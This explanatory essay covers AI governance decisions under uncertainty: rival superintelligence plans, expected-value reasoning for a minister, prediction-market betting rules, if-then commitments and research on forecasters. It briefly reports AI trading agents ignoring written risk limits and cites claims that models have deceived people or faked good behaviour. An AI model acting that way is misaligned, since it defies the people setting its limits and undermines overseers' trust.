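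| | Aschenbrenner | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds superintelligence | A project led by the US government, with democratic allies | Several companies in several countries |
| Pace | Fast, with some of the lead perhaps spent on safety | Slow, with superintelligence delayed until 2040 |
| China | Stay ahead | Agree on a slowdown that each side can verify |
| Openness | Keep weights and algorithms secret | Share everything except the weights |

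In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the US lead, and if necessary enforce, a regime to stop dangerous uses of AI from spreading. Other countries, including some that aren't democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for not building their own. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's recommendations, called Plan A. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the plan includes monitoring the world's major sources of computing power and deterring cheating by threatening to destroy computing hardware.

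Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both care about safety and growth, though Aschenbrenner may seem more concerned with power and growth and the AI Futures Project with safety. Aschenbrenner also worries about losing control of superintelligent systems, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers." *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy in Plan A would still roughly double every year.

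The two sides may nevertheless weigh the dangers differently. Aschenbrenner writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race, and *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains that he fears a stable totalitarian world regime if China wins. The AI Futures Project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Different weights alone could explain the different plans. Suppose everyone agrees that a national project would carry a 20% chance of losing control of AI and a 5% chance of domination by a rival, while a deal would carry a 10% chance of losing control and a 20% chance of domination. If the two disasters are equally bad, the project is better, with an expected harm of 0.25 against 0.30. If losing control is three times as bad, the deal is better, at 0.50 against 0.65.

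A disagreement about policy effects could explain the recommendations equally well. Suppose everyone considers the disasters equally bad, but one side thinks inspectors would catch most cheating, leaving only a 10% chance of domination under a deal. For that side, the deal is better, at 0.20 against 0.25. An outsider who saw only the recommendations couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Both sides defend their plans mostly by predicting the effects of policies. Aschenbrenner argues that private laboratories can't protect their secrets from Chinese spies, that ordinary regulation would be too slow during an explosion in AI abilities, and that competing companies might neglect safety. Kokotajlo argues that openness would let outsiders "check the AI company's homework", and that delay would give society time to solve the problems. Evidence about espionage, inspections or earlier arms treaties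 could change someone's mind about these claims. The two sides may also disagree about values, but probably less than the distance between their plans suggests.

Arguments often combine the two kinds of reason. A reader of *AI 2040* proposed restricting what AI researchers may publish or tell one another. One of the scenario's authors replied that this would probably damage the public's ability to assess AI risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The first reason is about the policy's effects, and the second is at least partly about values. The reader also put the chance of extinction or losing any real human control at 98% if the leading laboratories continue as they are, so some of the disagreement between them may have been about the forecast.

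The two plans also differ in what later events could show about them. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", because he expects the US government to take charge of AI by 2027 or 2028 whether or not people like it. But he also calls the project the only sane option. If the government does take charge, his forecast will have been good, but that won't settle whether the project was wise. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing even to an audience that probably won't listen. So if governments ignore the plan, that won't count against it either.

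### Whose values should the adviser use?

An adviser who recommends the testing rule because an incident would be 30 times as bad is relying on a value judgment that nobody asked the adviser to make. The minister, not the adviser, is accountable to parliament for the decision, so the adviser should normally use the minister's ratio. If the adviser thinks that ratio is too low, perhaps because the minister has never seen what happens when a hospital loses its computers, the adviser can describe what happens and argue openly for a higher one.

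But the minister's personal preferences aren't the right standard either, because she is deciding for other people. Patients would suffer from an incident, small developers would pay for the tests, and customers in other countries might gain from the safer models. Suppose an incident is 30 times as bad as the rule when everyone counts equally, and half the harm would fall on foreigners. If she counts only her own citizens, and they bear the whole cost of the rule, the ratio drops to 15 and she should reject the rule. She can't learn from a forecast whether to count foreigners, but an adviser can show her that the decision depends on it.

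An AI adviser may have a ratio that nobody has stated or chosen. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which shares some authors with the experiment on small models, describes a way to look for one. The method compares a model's choices with its stated beliefs and estimates the values that would explain the choices. It then separates the losses caused by wrong beliefs from those caused by values that differ from the user's. This shows which values the model behaves as if it had, but not what is happening inside it.

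The minister could do something similar with a few hypothetical rules. Suppose her AI adviser recommends a rule that cuts the risk by 6 percentage points but rejects an equally expensive one that cuts it by 3. If the adviser is consistent, it treats an incident as somewhere between 17 and 33 times as bad as the cost of either rule. If the minister's own figure is 12, she should reject both rules, even if she believes all the adviser's forecasts.

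## Turning a probability into a decision

Even with an agreed forecast and a settled view of the stakes, the minister has to choose how much to do, when to do it and how easy it should be to undo. People betting in a prediction market, where they buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, make similar choices with their money. Researchers can keep a forecast fixed, change the betting rule and compare the winnings to see how much they depend on using the probability well.

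### Accuracy without profit

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Market price | 80 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Forecaster's probability | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The forecaster and the market are both badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer to the truth. The squared errors add up to 0.92 for the forecaster and 0.98 for the market.

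The forecaster bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule that J. L. Kelly published in 1956. Kelly betting chooses the stakes that make a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run, provided the bettor's probabilities are right. Here it means dividing each dollar in the same proportions as the forecast, with 64 cents on the first outcome, 32 on the second and 4 on the third. At the market's prices, this buys 0.8, 3.2 and 0.4 contracts. The average payout is

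0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.72,

so the forecaster loses 28 cents of every dollar on average, while expecting to gain 55. The contracts on the first outcome cost 64 cents and are worth only 8.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can also make money. In another of Gu and colleagues' examples, an event has a 60% chance of happening, the market price is 50 cents, and the forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 percentage points and the market by 10. But the forecaster buys contracts for 50 cents that are worth 60, for an average profit of 10 cents each.

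A forecaster can choose the favorable side of every bet and still lose money by staking too much. For a yes-or-no event, Kelly betting stakes a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the bettor's money, where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the price of a bet that pays $1. With a forecast of 90% and a price of 50 cents, that fraction is four-fifths. If the forecaster starts with $100, makes ten such bets in a row and wins six, each win multiplies the money by 1.8 and each loss by 0.2, which leaves about $5. Someone who knew the true probability was 60% would have bet on the same side but staked a fifth each time, and finished with about $122.

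### AI forecasters in the market

Language models have had similar trouble. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe Prophet Arena, a continuing test of AI forecasters on real prediction markets. They simulated betting $1 on whichever side of each contract a model's forecast favoured. All 23 models lost money, getting back between 81 and 98 cents per dollar.

Gu and colleagues say that several of these models beat the market on accuracy. In the results that Yang and colleagues published in October 2025, only two models did, both versions of GPT-5, and the better one's lead (a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.187) was within the margin of error. Accuracy and returns did diverge further down the table, though, where GPT-4o ranked sixteenth for accuracy and second for returns. Some of that difference is noise, because returns varied a lot from event to event. Betting with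 the market's own probabilities returned only 90 cents per dollar, so trading costs probably explain some of the losses too.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, kept the forecasts fixed and changed only the betting rule. They replayed an AI agent's archived forecasts in three main ways:

- Staking $10 on every forecast that seemed to offer a profit lost 10.7%.
- Staking more where the agent disagreed more with the market lost 55.5%.
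- Dropping doubtful forecasts, staking a quarter of what Kelly betting recommends and capping the risk gained 15.9%.

These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% to every question. The replay covered only 58 trades, and the researchers designed the winning rule themselves. The replay is weak evidence that their rule would keep making money, but it shows how much the choice of rule can change the result.

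Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which six AI models each traded $10,000 for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. The models often did not follow written instructions about limiting risk, and only the limits that programmers had built into the software held.

### A betting rule that works

Gu and colleagues prove that a suitable rule can turn better accuracy into profit. They call it proper betting, and there is a version for every proper scoring rule. The Brier version buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price, and bets against any outcome that the forecaster thinks is overpriced. Its average profit is

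profit = accuracy edge + disagreement − trading loss.

The accuracy edge is how much better the forecaster's expected score is than the market's. Disagreement is the squared distance between the forecast and the prices. The trading loss comes from the bettor's own purchases pushing prices up.

In the example with three outcomes, the forecaster would bet against the first and third outcomes and for the second. Ignoring the trading loss, the average profit would be 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14, whereas Kelly betting lost 0.28. By the same formula, the inaccurate forecaster made money because the disagreement was worth 0.32, which more than offset an accuracy edge of −0.16.

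The guarantee holds only if the forecaster is actually more accurate than the market, which nobody can check for a single event, and the market is liquid enough for the disagreement to cover the trading loss. Even then, the theorem guarantees only a positive average profit and doesn't limit the risk. Gu and colleagues prove that any other rule with the same guarantee is essentially the same as proper betting. For a yes-or-no event, however, this determines only which side to take, and the bettor still has to decide how much to stake.

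They tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts from 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The five that were more accurate than the market made simulated returns of 26% to 39%, and some of the less accurate ones also made money. Kelly betting lost everything for 17 of the 18. For the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, it multiplied the starting money by more than 13, though that figure is extremely uncertain. The simulation assumed that the bets wouldn't move prices.

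Gu and colleagues also tried a version of proper betting with real money. A Gemini 3 agent turned $200 into $360.67 in 26 days on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Without the agent's three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%. The researchers were testing whether the method could work despite fees and thin markets, and they say the trial doesn't show that it is reliably profitable.

### Why laws are harder than bets

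A bettor who believes an event has a 60% chance can compare that with the price of a contract, such as 50 cents for one that pays $1. The minister has no market price to compare with her adviser's 10% estimate. She has to work out her own break-even probability from the stakes and what the rule would change, both of which are uncertain.

The minister also can't repeat the decision, so a rule with good results on average may be little comfort to her. The Kalshi agent, by contrast, won only about half its bets but still finished ahead, because it traded in 129 markets and could recover from its mistakes.

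The stakes are disputed too, whereas all bettors agree that $20 is twice as much as $10.

Experienced bettors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, because they know their probabilities may be wrong. Staking less limits their losses, but a minister who responds to uncertainty by adopting only a quarter of the rule, or none of it, may leave the country more exposed to an incident.

### Acting now or learning first

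The minister can sometimes reduce her uncertainty before she decides. Her advisers expect the testing rule to cut the risk from 10% to 4%, but that 6-point cut could be the average of two possibilities they think are equally likely. If the tests work, the rule removes all 10 points, and if they mostly fail, it removes only 2. The loss from an incident is 20 times the rule's cost, and all losses and benefits below are in units of that cost.

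If the minister adopts the rule now, it is worth 0.06 × 20 − 1 = 0.2 on average.

If she could first find out whether the tests work, she would adopt the rule only if they do. Adopting it would be worth 0.10 × 20 − 1 = 1 if the tests work. If they mostly fail, it would be worth 0.02 × 20 − 1 = −0.6, so she would reject it and get 0. Finding out first is therefore worth 0.5 on average, which is 0.3 more than deciding without the information.

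But an incident might happen while she waits. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over the year, only this year counts, and she pays the full cost of the rule whenever she adopts it. If the tests work, a three-month delay loses a quarter of the protection, which is worth 0.5. The tests have a 50% chance of working, so the delay loses 0.25 on average and learning first is worth only 0.25. A study that takes longer than about three and a half months isn't worth waiting for.

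| The minister's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now and keep it | 0.20 |
| Wait three months for a study that is always right | 0.25 |
| Wait three months for a study that is right 80% of the time | 0.13 |
| Adopt the rule now, and drop it after three months if the tests fail | 0.30 |

The last choice assumes that three months of running the tests would show whether they work, and that the minister could recover half the cost by dropping the rule. It does best because she is protected while she learns. Karnofsky (2024) similarly argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that releasing AI safety measures early and improving them through use may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. But governments don't always drop rules that fail, and if the minister couldn't recover any of the cost, she would have no reason to drop this one.

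The advisers' forecasting records would not show any of this. An adviser who is certain that the rule removes 6 points and one who is split between 10 and 2 would both forecast a 4% chance of an incident under the rule, and would get the same Brier score. A study of the tests is a waste of time for the first adviser, but for the second it might be worth more than adopting the rule straight away. The minister therefore needs to ask how uncertain each adviser is about the 6 points, and what could resolve that uncertainty before she has to decide.

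### Choosing what works in many futures

Those calculations relied on everyone accepting the equal odds. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes a harder situation, "deep uncertainty", in which the people involved don't know or can't agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Many arguments about AI fit this description.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for such cases called robust decision making, which planners use for water supplies, energy and coastal protection. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that conventional planning starts with a best estimate of the future, while robust decision making starts with the actions under consideration. Analysts use computers to test each action in a very large number of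 plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They can then revise the action and compare what different versions would gain and lose. They want an action with acceptable results in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

Lempert (2019) says in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. One reason is that people who want different policies can spend years arguing over a forecast. If they test the policies first, they may find one they can all accept.

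A real analysis might use thousands of futures, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the minister is also considering a narrow rule, which covers only the riskiest models at first and lets her extend it quickly. The table compares each option with doing nothing, again in units of the full rule's cost.

| | High danger, tests work | High danger, tests fail | Low danger |
|---|---|---|---|
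| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full rule | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Narrow rule | 2.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The narrow rule isn't the best option in any column, but it is never more than 0.5 worse than the best. The full rule can be 1 worse, and doing nothing can be 3 worse. A minister who wants to avoid a large mistake would choose the narrow rule, without having to estimate how likely each future is.

### Deciding in advance

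Some AI policies deal with uncertainty by tying an action to a future event. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, describes how a developer or government commits to putting certain safeguards in place if an AI model gains a particular ability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. His tripwire, the ability that triggers the commitment, is advising someone with no relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model can do this may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the model's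 weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them.

People can support the commitment without agreeing on when AI will reach the tripwire. Suppose the tests cost 0.05 and the safeguards cost 1. Someone who sees a 5% chance of reaching the tripwire expects to pay 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. Someone who sees a 60% chance expects to pay 0.65, but also thinks the safeguards will probably be needed. Forecasts are still useful for planning, because a developer that expects to reach the tripwire in two years has to start work on the safeguards now.

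By 2024, three leading companies had published policies along these lines. OpenAI's policy at the time sorted models into four levels of risk, from low to critical. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or below. OpenAI labeled the policy a beta version, and Karnofsky describes the whole approach as experimental.

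Karnofsky also lists several weaknesses. Tests can miss an ability that appears when someone gives the model better tools or instructions. Some dangers build up through many small incidents and never cross a clear line. And a company that keeps its commitment may lose ground to one that made none. For this last case, he says early voluntary commitments can include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes it easier for companies to sign up, but it applies when competition is fiercest, which may be when the commitment matters most. He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to be enough in the long run and wants regulation to back them.

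Critics doubt that anyone will stop AI development when the conditions for stopping are met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what people might have promised in 2020, such as pausing development if models seemed to deceive people or fake good behaviour. It argues that models have now done these things or come close, so companies should pause.

A defender could answer that people have learned since 2020 which warning signs matter. That may be true in some cases, but a company that didn't want to stop would say the same thing. If people wrote down why they chose each tripwire and what evidence would justify moving it, others could more easily tell the difference.

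*There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* discusses a treaty under which countries would act together once frontier models show certain dangerous abilities. One objection is that countries would be racing toward the danger and hoping they could stop in time. This objection is strongest if the abilities arrive suddenly or the safeguards take years to build. An earlier trigger would leave more time but cause more false alarms.

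### The forecaster's reply

A forecaster can object that these methods hide probabilities without removing them. The minister's choice of the narrow rule is an example. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is high and the tests work. The full rule's average value is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), and the narrow rule's is 2.5*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*). The narrow rule is the best of the three options only if *p* is between about 14% and 55%. If she chooses it to get the best average result, she is acting as if *p* is in that range, even if she has never thought about the number.

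Choosing which futures to list also depends on probabilities. Suppose someone adds a fourth future in which spies steal a model's weights from the testers, where the full rule is worth −20 and the narrow rule −8. Doing nothing then becomes the option with the smallest worst-case mistake, at 3. The minister could reasonably leave out the fourth future if it is far-fetched enough, but deciding that it is requires a judgment about probability.

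This seems right, so robust decision making still requires forecasting. But the minister doesn't need to know whether *p* is 20% or 50%, because the narrow rule is best at both. Advisers who have argued about that number for years could stop arguing and support the same rule.

The reply applies to if-then commitments too. A test result rarely proves that a model is dangerous, so whoever sets the tripwire has to decide how much evidence is enough. For a minister who thinks an incident is 30 times as bad as the testing rule, the threshold is 5.6%. A model at that threshold is still very likely to be harmless, so a tripwire that requires proof of danger would trigger far too late.

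## Whether skilled forecasters are also better at other judgment

Forecasting and strategic judgment are different skills, but the same people may be good at both. If they are, the minister can treat her adviser's forecasting record as a sign of abilities it doesn't measure. Researchers have found that the best forecasters do better on several other tests of reasoning, but those tests seem more like forecasting than like deciding whether to pass a law.

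### Superforecasters in the laboratory

In 2017, Mellers and colleagues ran the most direct test. They started from four standards psychologists use to grade judgments. Accuracy, which a Brier score measures, is agreement with what happens. Coherence is agreement with the rules of probability. Consistency means treating similar cases alike, and discrimination means treating different cases differently. Superforecasters had already excelled at accuracy, so the researchers tested them on the other three.

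The first of two online surveys had answers from 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournaments and 92 undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The second, six months later, had answers from 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates.

One task tested how participants interpreted probability words. They imagined reading in an intelligence report that it was "likely" that China would seize a disputed shoal by the end of 2014, then gave the number they thought "likely" stood for and the lowest and highest numbers it could plausibly mean. Other participants saw the same word attached to a different event. The superforecasters' interpretations were no more consistent across events than anyone else's, but their ranges were narrower. In the second survey, their range for "almost impossible" averaged 15 percentage points, compared with 26 for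 regular forecasters and 33 for students. They also put more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain", which the researchers counted as better discrimination. A narrow range shows that a reader has a definite meaning in mind, though it may not be the one the writer intended.

Two medical puzzles more closely resembled decisions. In one, a patient has an 80% chance of disease A and a 20% chance of disease B, and the physician can run one of two tests. The first is positive in 90% of patients with A and 20% of those without it. The second is positive in 90% of patients with B and 10% of those without it. The second test is better, because a physician who treats whichever disease looks more likely after the test will be right 90% of the time with the second and 88% with the first. Many people prefer the first because it will probably confirm the diagnosis they already favour.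 Among superforecasters, 77% chose the second test, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of students.

In the other puzzle, the patient has an 80% chance of one disease, and a scan can only tell apart two rarer ones. Whatever the scan shows, the main disease remains at least twice as likely as either of the others, so the physician will treat it anyway. Superforecasters correctly declined the scan 71% of the time, regular forecasters 63% and students 38%, though the gap between the two groups of forecasters could easily be due to chance. The minister needs this skill when she decides whether to wait for a study of the safety tests, but nobody has given her the probabilities.

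The superforecasters were not significantly better than the regular forecasters or the students at choosing evidence in an espionage game. Participants had to work out which of two teams, Red or Blue, had sent a coded message, and could steal two of four data logs. A log showing how often Red uses a certain cipher is of little use without the matching log for Blue. Two of the six possible pairs match, so someone choosing at random would pick a matching pair 33% of the time. The superforecasters did so 41% of the time, the regular forecasters 36% and the students 32%. Only the superforecasters did significantly better than chance.

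They were furthest ahead on five problems that require Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In one problem, 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them will test positive, as will about 95 of the 990 without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8% chance of having cancer. The table shows how many people came within one percentage point of the right answer to each problem.

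| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which urn a ball came from | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer after a positive test | 8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cracked engine part after a positive test | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Which jar a cookie came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV after a positive test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Even so, most superforecasters got three of the five problems wrong, and their wrong answers were generally about as far off as those of regular forecasters and students. Superforecasters seem to have been more likely to know or apply a particular rule, but those who didn't were no better at judging the evidence than anyone else.

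### How closely the skills go together

Mellers and colleagues also checked whether people who did well on one standard did well on the others. The correlations between coherence, consistency and discrimination ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, scores on one standard account for only 4% of the variation in scores on another.

They then combined each person's test results into one score. Its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated the correlations at 0.73 and above 0.8. They suggested that good judgment may be more of a single ability than psychologists had thought.

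The corrected figures are probably too high. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the combined score's reliability, which the published figures imply was only about 0.40 in the first survey and 0.51 in the second. The researchers estimated reliability from how strongly the test scores correlated with one another. This method counts any real difference between the skills tested as noise, so it assumes much of what the correction is supposed to show.

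The uncorrected figures also reflect other differences between the groups. The forecasters were 37 years old on average and all had degrees, while the students were about 20. The regular forecasters had worked alone, without training in probability, while the superforecasters had worked in teams that shared information and reviewed their mistakes. Intelligence may explain some of the link, since earlier studies found that it correlates modestly with both accuracy and coherence.

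The reason superforecasters are better at Bayes' rule matters more to the minister if her adviser is an AI system than if the adviser is a person. If education or years in a good team improved both a person's forecasts and their other reasoning, an AI system with the same Brier score may not reason as well in other ways.

A larger problem is that none of the tasks tested framing, generating options or weighing values. Each puzzle came with a stated problem, a list of possible answers and a goal, such as treating the right disease. Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked MBA students to list their objectives before a decision. Nobody gave the superforecasters this task, so the surveys can't show whether they would have forgotten fewer objectives than the students did.

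Research on business provides a little evidence on this. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites a study in which MBA students who considered more distinct factors were better at predicting which crowdfunding projects would succeed. Considering many factors is part of framing a problem well, so this slightly supports a link between forecasting skill and other judgment. The paper also cites a study in which experience of carrying out projects made entrepreneurs worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market, so practice at doing something doesn't necessarily make people better at forecasting it.

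### Forecasters, experts and intelligence analysts

Goldstein and colleagues didn't test superforecasters separately, but Mellers and colleagues cite their study for the famous claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. Such a result would be impressive, since the analysts had access to secret information.

A review by technicalities and Yagudin (2022), *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, and the discussion that followed it revealed the mistake. Goldstein and colleagues compared a prediction market for intelligence analysts with various ways of combining the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. The method that beat the market by about 30% combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or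 100%. A representative of Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

Much of the advantage seems to have come from how the project combined the forecasts. When its forecasters traded in a prediction market, as the analysts did, the two markets performed about equally well. A simple average of the forecasters' predictions did notably worse than the analysts.

One reader of the review added that intelligence analysts tend to specialise, and that nobody knows whether the analysts in the study forecast only on their own subjects. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. If so, the study provides little evidence about how forecasters compare with experts in the experts' own fields.

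Technicalities and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one, an unpublished extension of another study, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. The reviewers suggested, with 40% confidence, that expertise may matter more in complex fields such as machine learning. That gives the minister some reason to keep her technical specialists even if her adviser has a much better forecasting record than they do.

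### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI. Some questions closed within about two years, and others run to 2100. Participants could earn money by forecasting accurately and by persuading one another.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. On these, superforecasters and subject-matter experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple methods, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

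On AI, both groups expected much less progress than there was. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
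| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. They may generally expect less technological change than experts do, which made their forecasts better on climate but worse on AI. An adviser with that habit could build an excellent record in slow-moving fields and then be badly wrong about AI.

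Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about the distant future. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI. The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it had almost no correlation with views on any of the long-run risks.

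This doesn't show that near-term accuracy is useless for judging long-run risk, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. There were also only 38 questions, and most weren't about AI. But near-term scores may never separate the two sides well. The tournament's report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least worried about AI. Two advisers who agree about the next three years but disagree about the next eighty will get similar Brier scores on near-term questions, whichever of them is right about the long run.

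Discussion didn't settle the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions as the risk of an embarrassing score became more remote. If so, the habits people show when someone will soon check their forecasts don't always last when nobody will check for decades.

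There are other possible explanations. One participant thought written comments were a poor format for such complicated arguments and would have preferred calls. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half the experts dropped out.

In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Suppose a minister thinks such a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of a rule that removes 60% of the risk. She should adopt the rule if the risk is above 0.17%, so her decision depends on which group she believes. The superforecasters' good records on elections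 and wars are some evidence in their favour, but the tournament gives her little reason to rely on those records for this question.

### When practice makes people expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) explained why experience makes experts reliable in some fields and not in others. People can learn to judge well if similar signs are regularly followed by similar results, and if they get repeated practice with quick, clear feedback. Mellers and colleagues give meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as examples of experts who are well calibrated in their own fields. They also cite studies in which parole officers, court judges and investment managers predicted poorly.

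A meteorologist who forecasts each day whether it will rain can check 3,650 forecasts in ten years, while an adviser who forecasts each year whether there will be a serious AI incident can check only ten. If the risk is 10% a year, perhaps one of those ten years will have an incident. AI models will also have changed completely in that time, so what the adviser learned from the first few years may not apply to the last few.

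AI governance includes several kinds of task, though, and some meet the conditions much better than others.

| The adviser's task | Is the environment regular? | How soon is there feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast next quarter's test scores for AI models | Fairly, because scores often follow a trend | Within months |
| Forecast whether parliament will pass a bill | Partly, because procedures repeat but politics changes | Months or a few years |
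| Forecast a serious incident | Hardly, because there are few similar cases | A year, and the answer is usually "no" |
| Recommend a testing rule | Hardly, because each rule and its setting are new | Years, and never for the rejected option |
| Forecast a catastrophe by 2100 | No, because nothing like it has happened | Too late to learn from |

An adviser can become expert at the tasks near the top of the table and earn most of their record there, but the minister wants help with the tasks lower down, where even long experience may not have taught the adviser much. She should be especially wary of an adviser who feels strongly that a rule will work but can't explain why, because such feelings become reliable through practice.

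Some of the researchers who built forecasting tournaments accept this limit. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe existential risk as a field with extreme stakes, slow feedback on accuracy and few good early signs of outcomes. They say tournaments are poorly suited to producing forecasts people can act on in this field, and they propose improving questions and explanations as well as forecasts.

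Superforecasters became good at predicting geopolitics even though it isn't very regular either. Tournaments improved the feedback by breaking the subject into hundreds of short questions and scoring every answer. Advisers could practise in the same way on small, frequent effects of AI policy, such as how many flaws a new test will find. That would probably help them with similar questions, but it is less clear that it would help them decide whether a country should have the test at all.

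### AI systems against the best forecasters

The minister's adviser may be an AI system, and the best AI systems have quickly become about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the best model in its sample, with a Brier score of 0.101, was less accurate than superforecasters, who scored 0.081. It projected that language models would catch up in late 2026.

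In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had already reached parity with superforecasters. ForecastBench is a continuing test that takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall and ranked above them on the market questions. It uses several language models, searches for recent information and breaks each question into smaller ones.

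Critics object that the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the comparison with today's systems relies on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the age of the answers is a problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest time horizons and those based on data series.

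The market questions may also reward copying, because ForecastBench tells forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August scored worse than that price. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none reliably beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Someone who repeated the price each time would therefore have looked like an excellent forecaster without using any judgment.

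Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving the same new questions to AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead over the ten best bots fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The last two leads are small enough to be due to chance.

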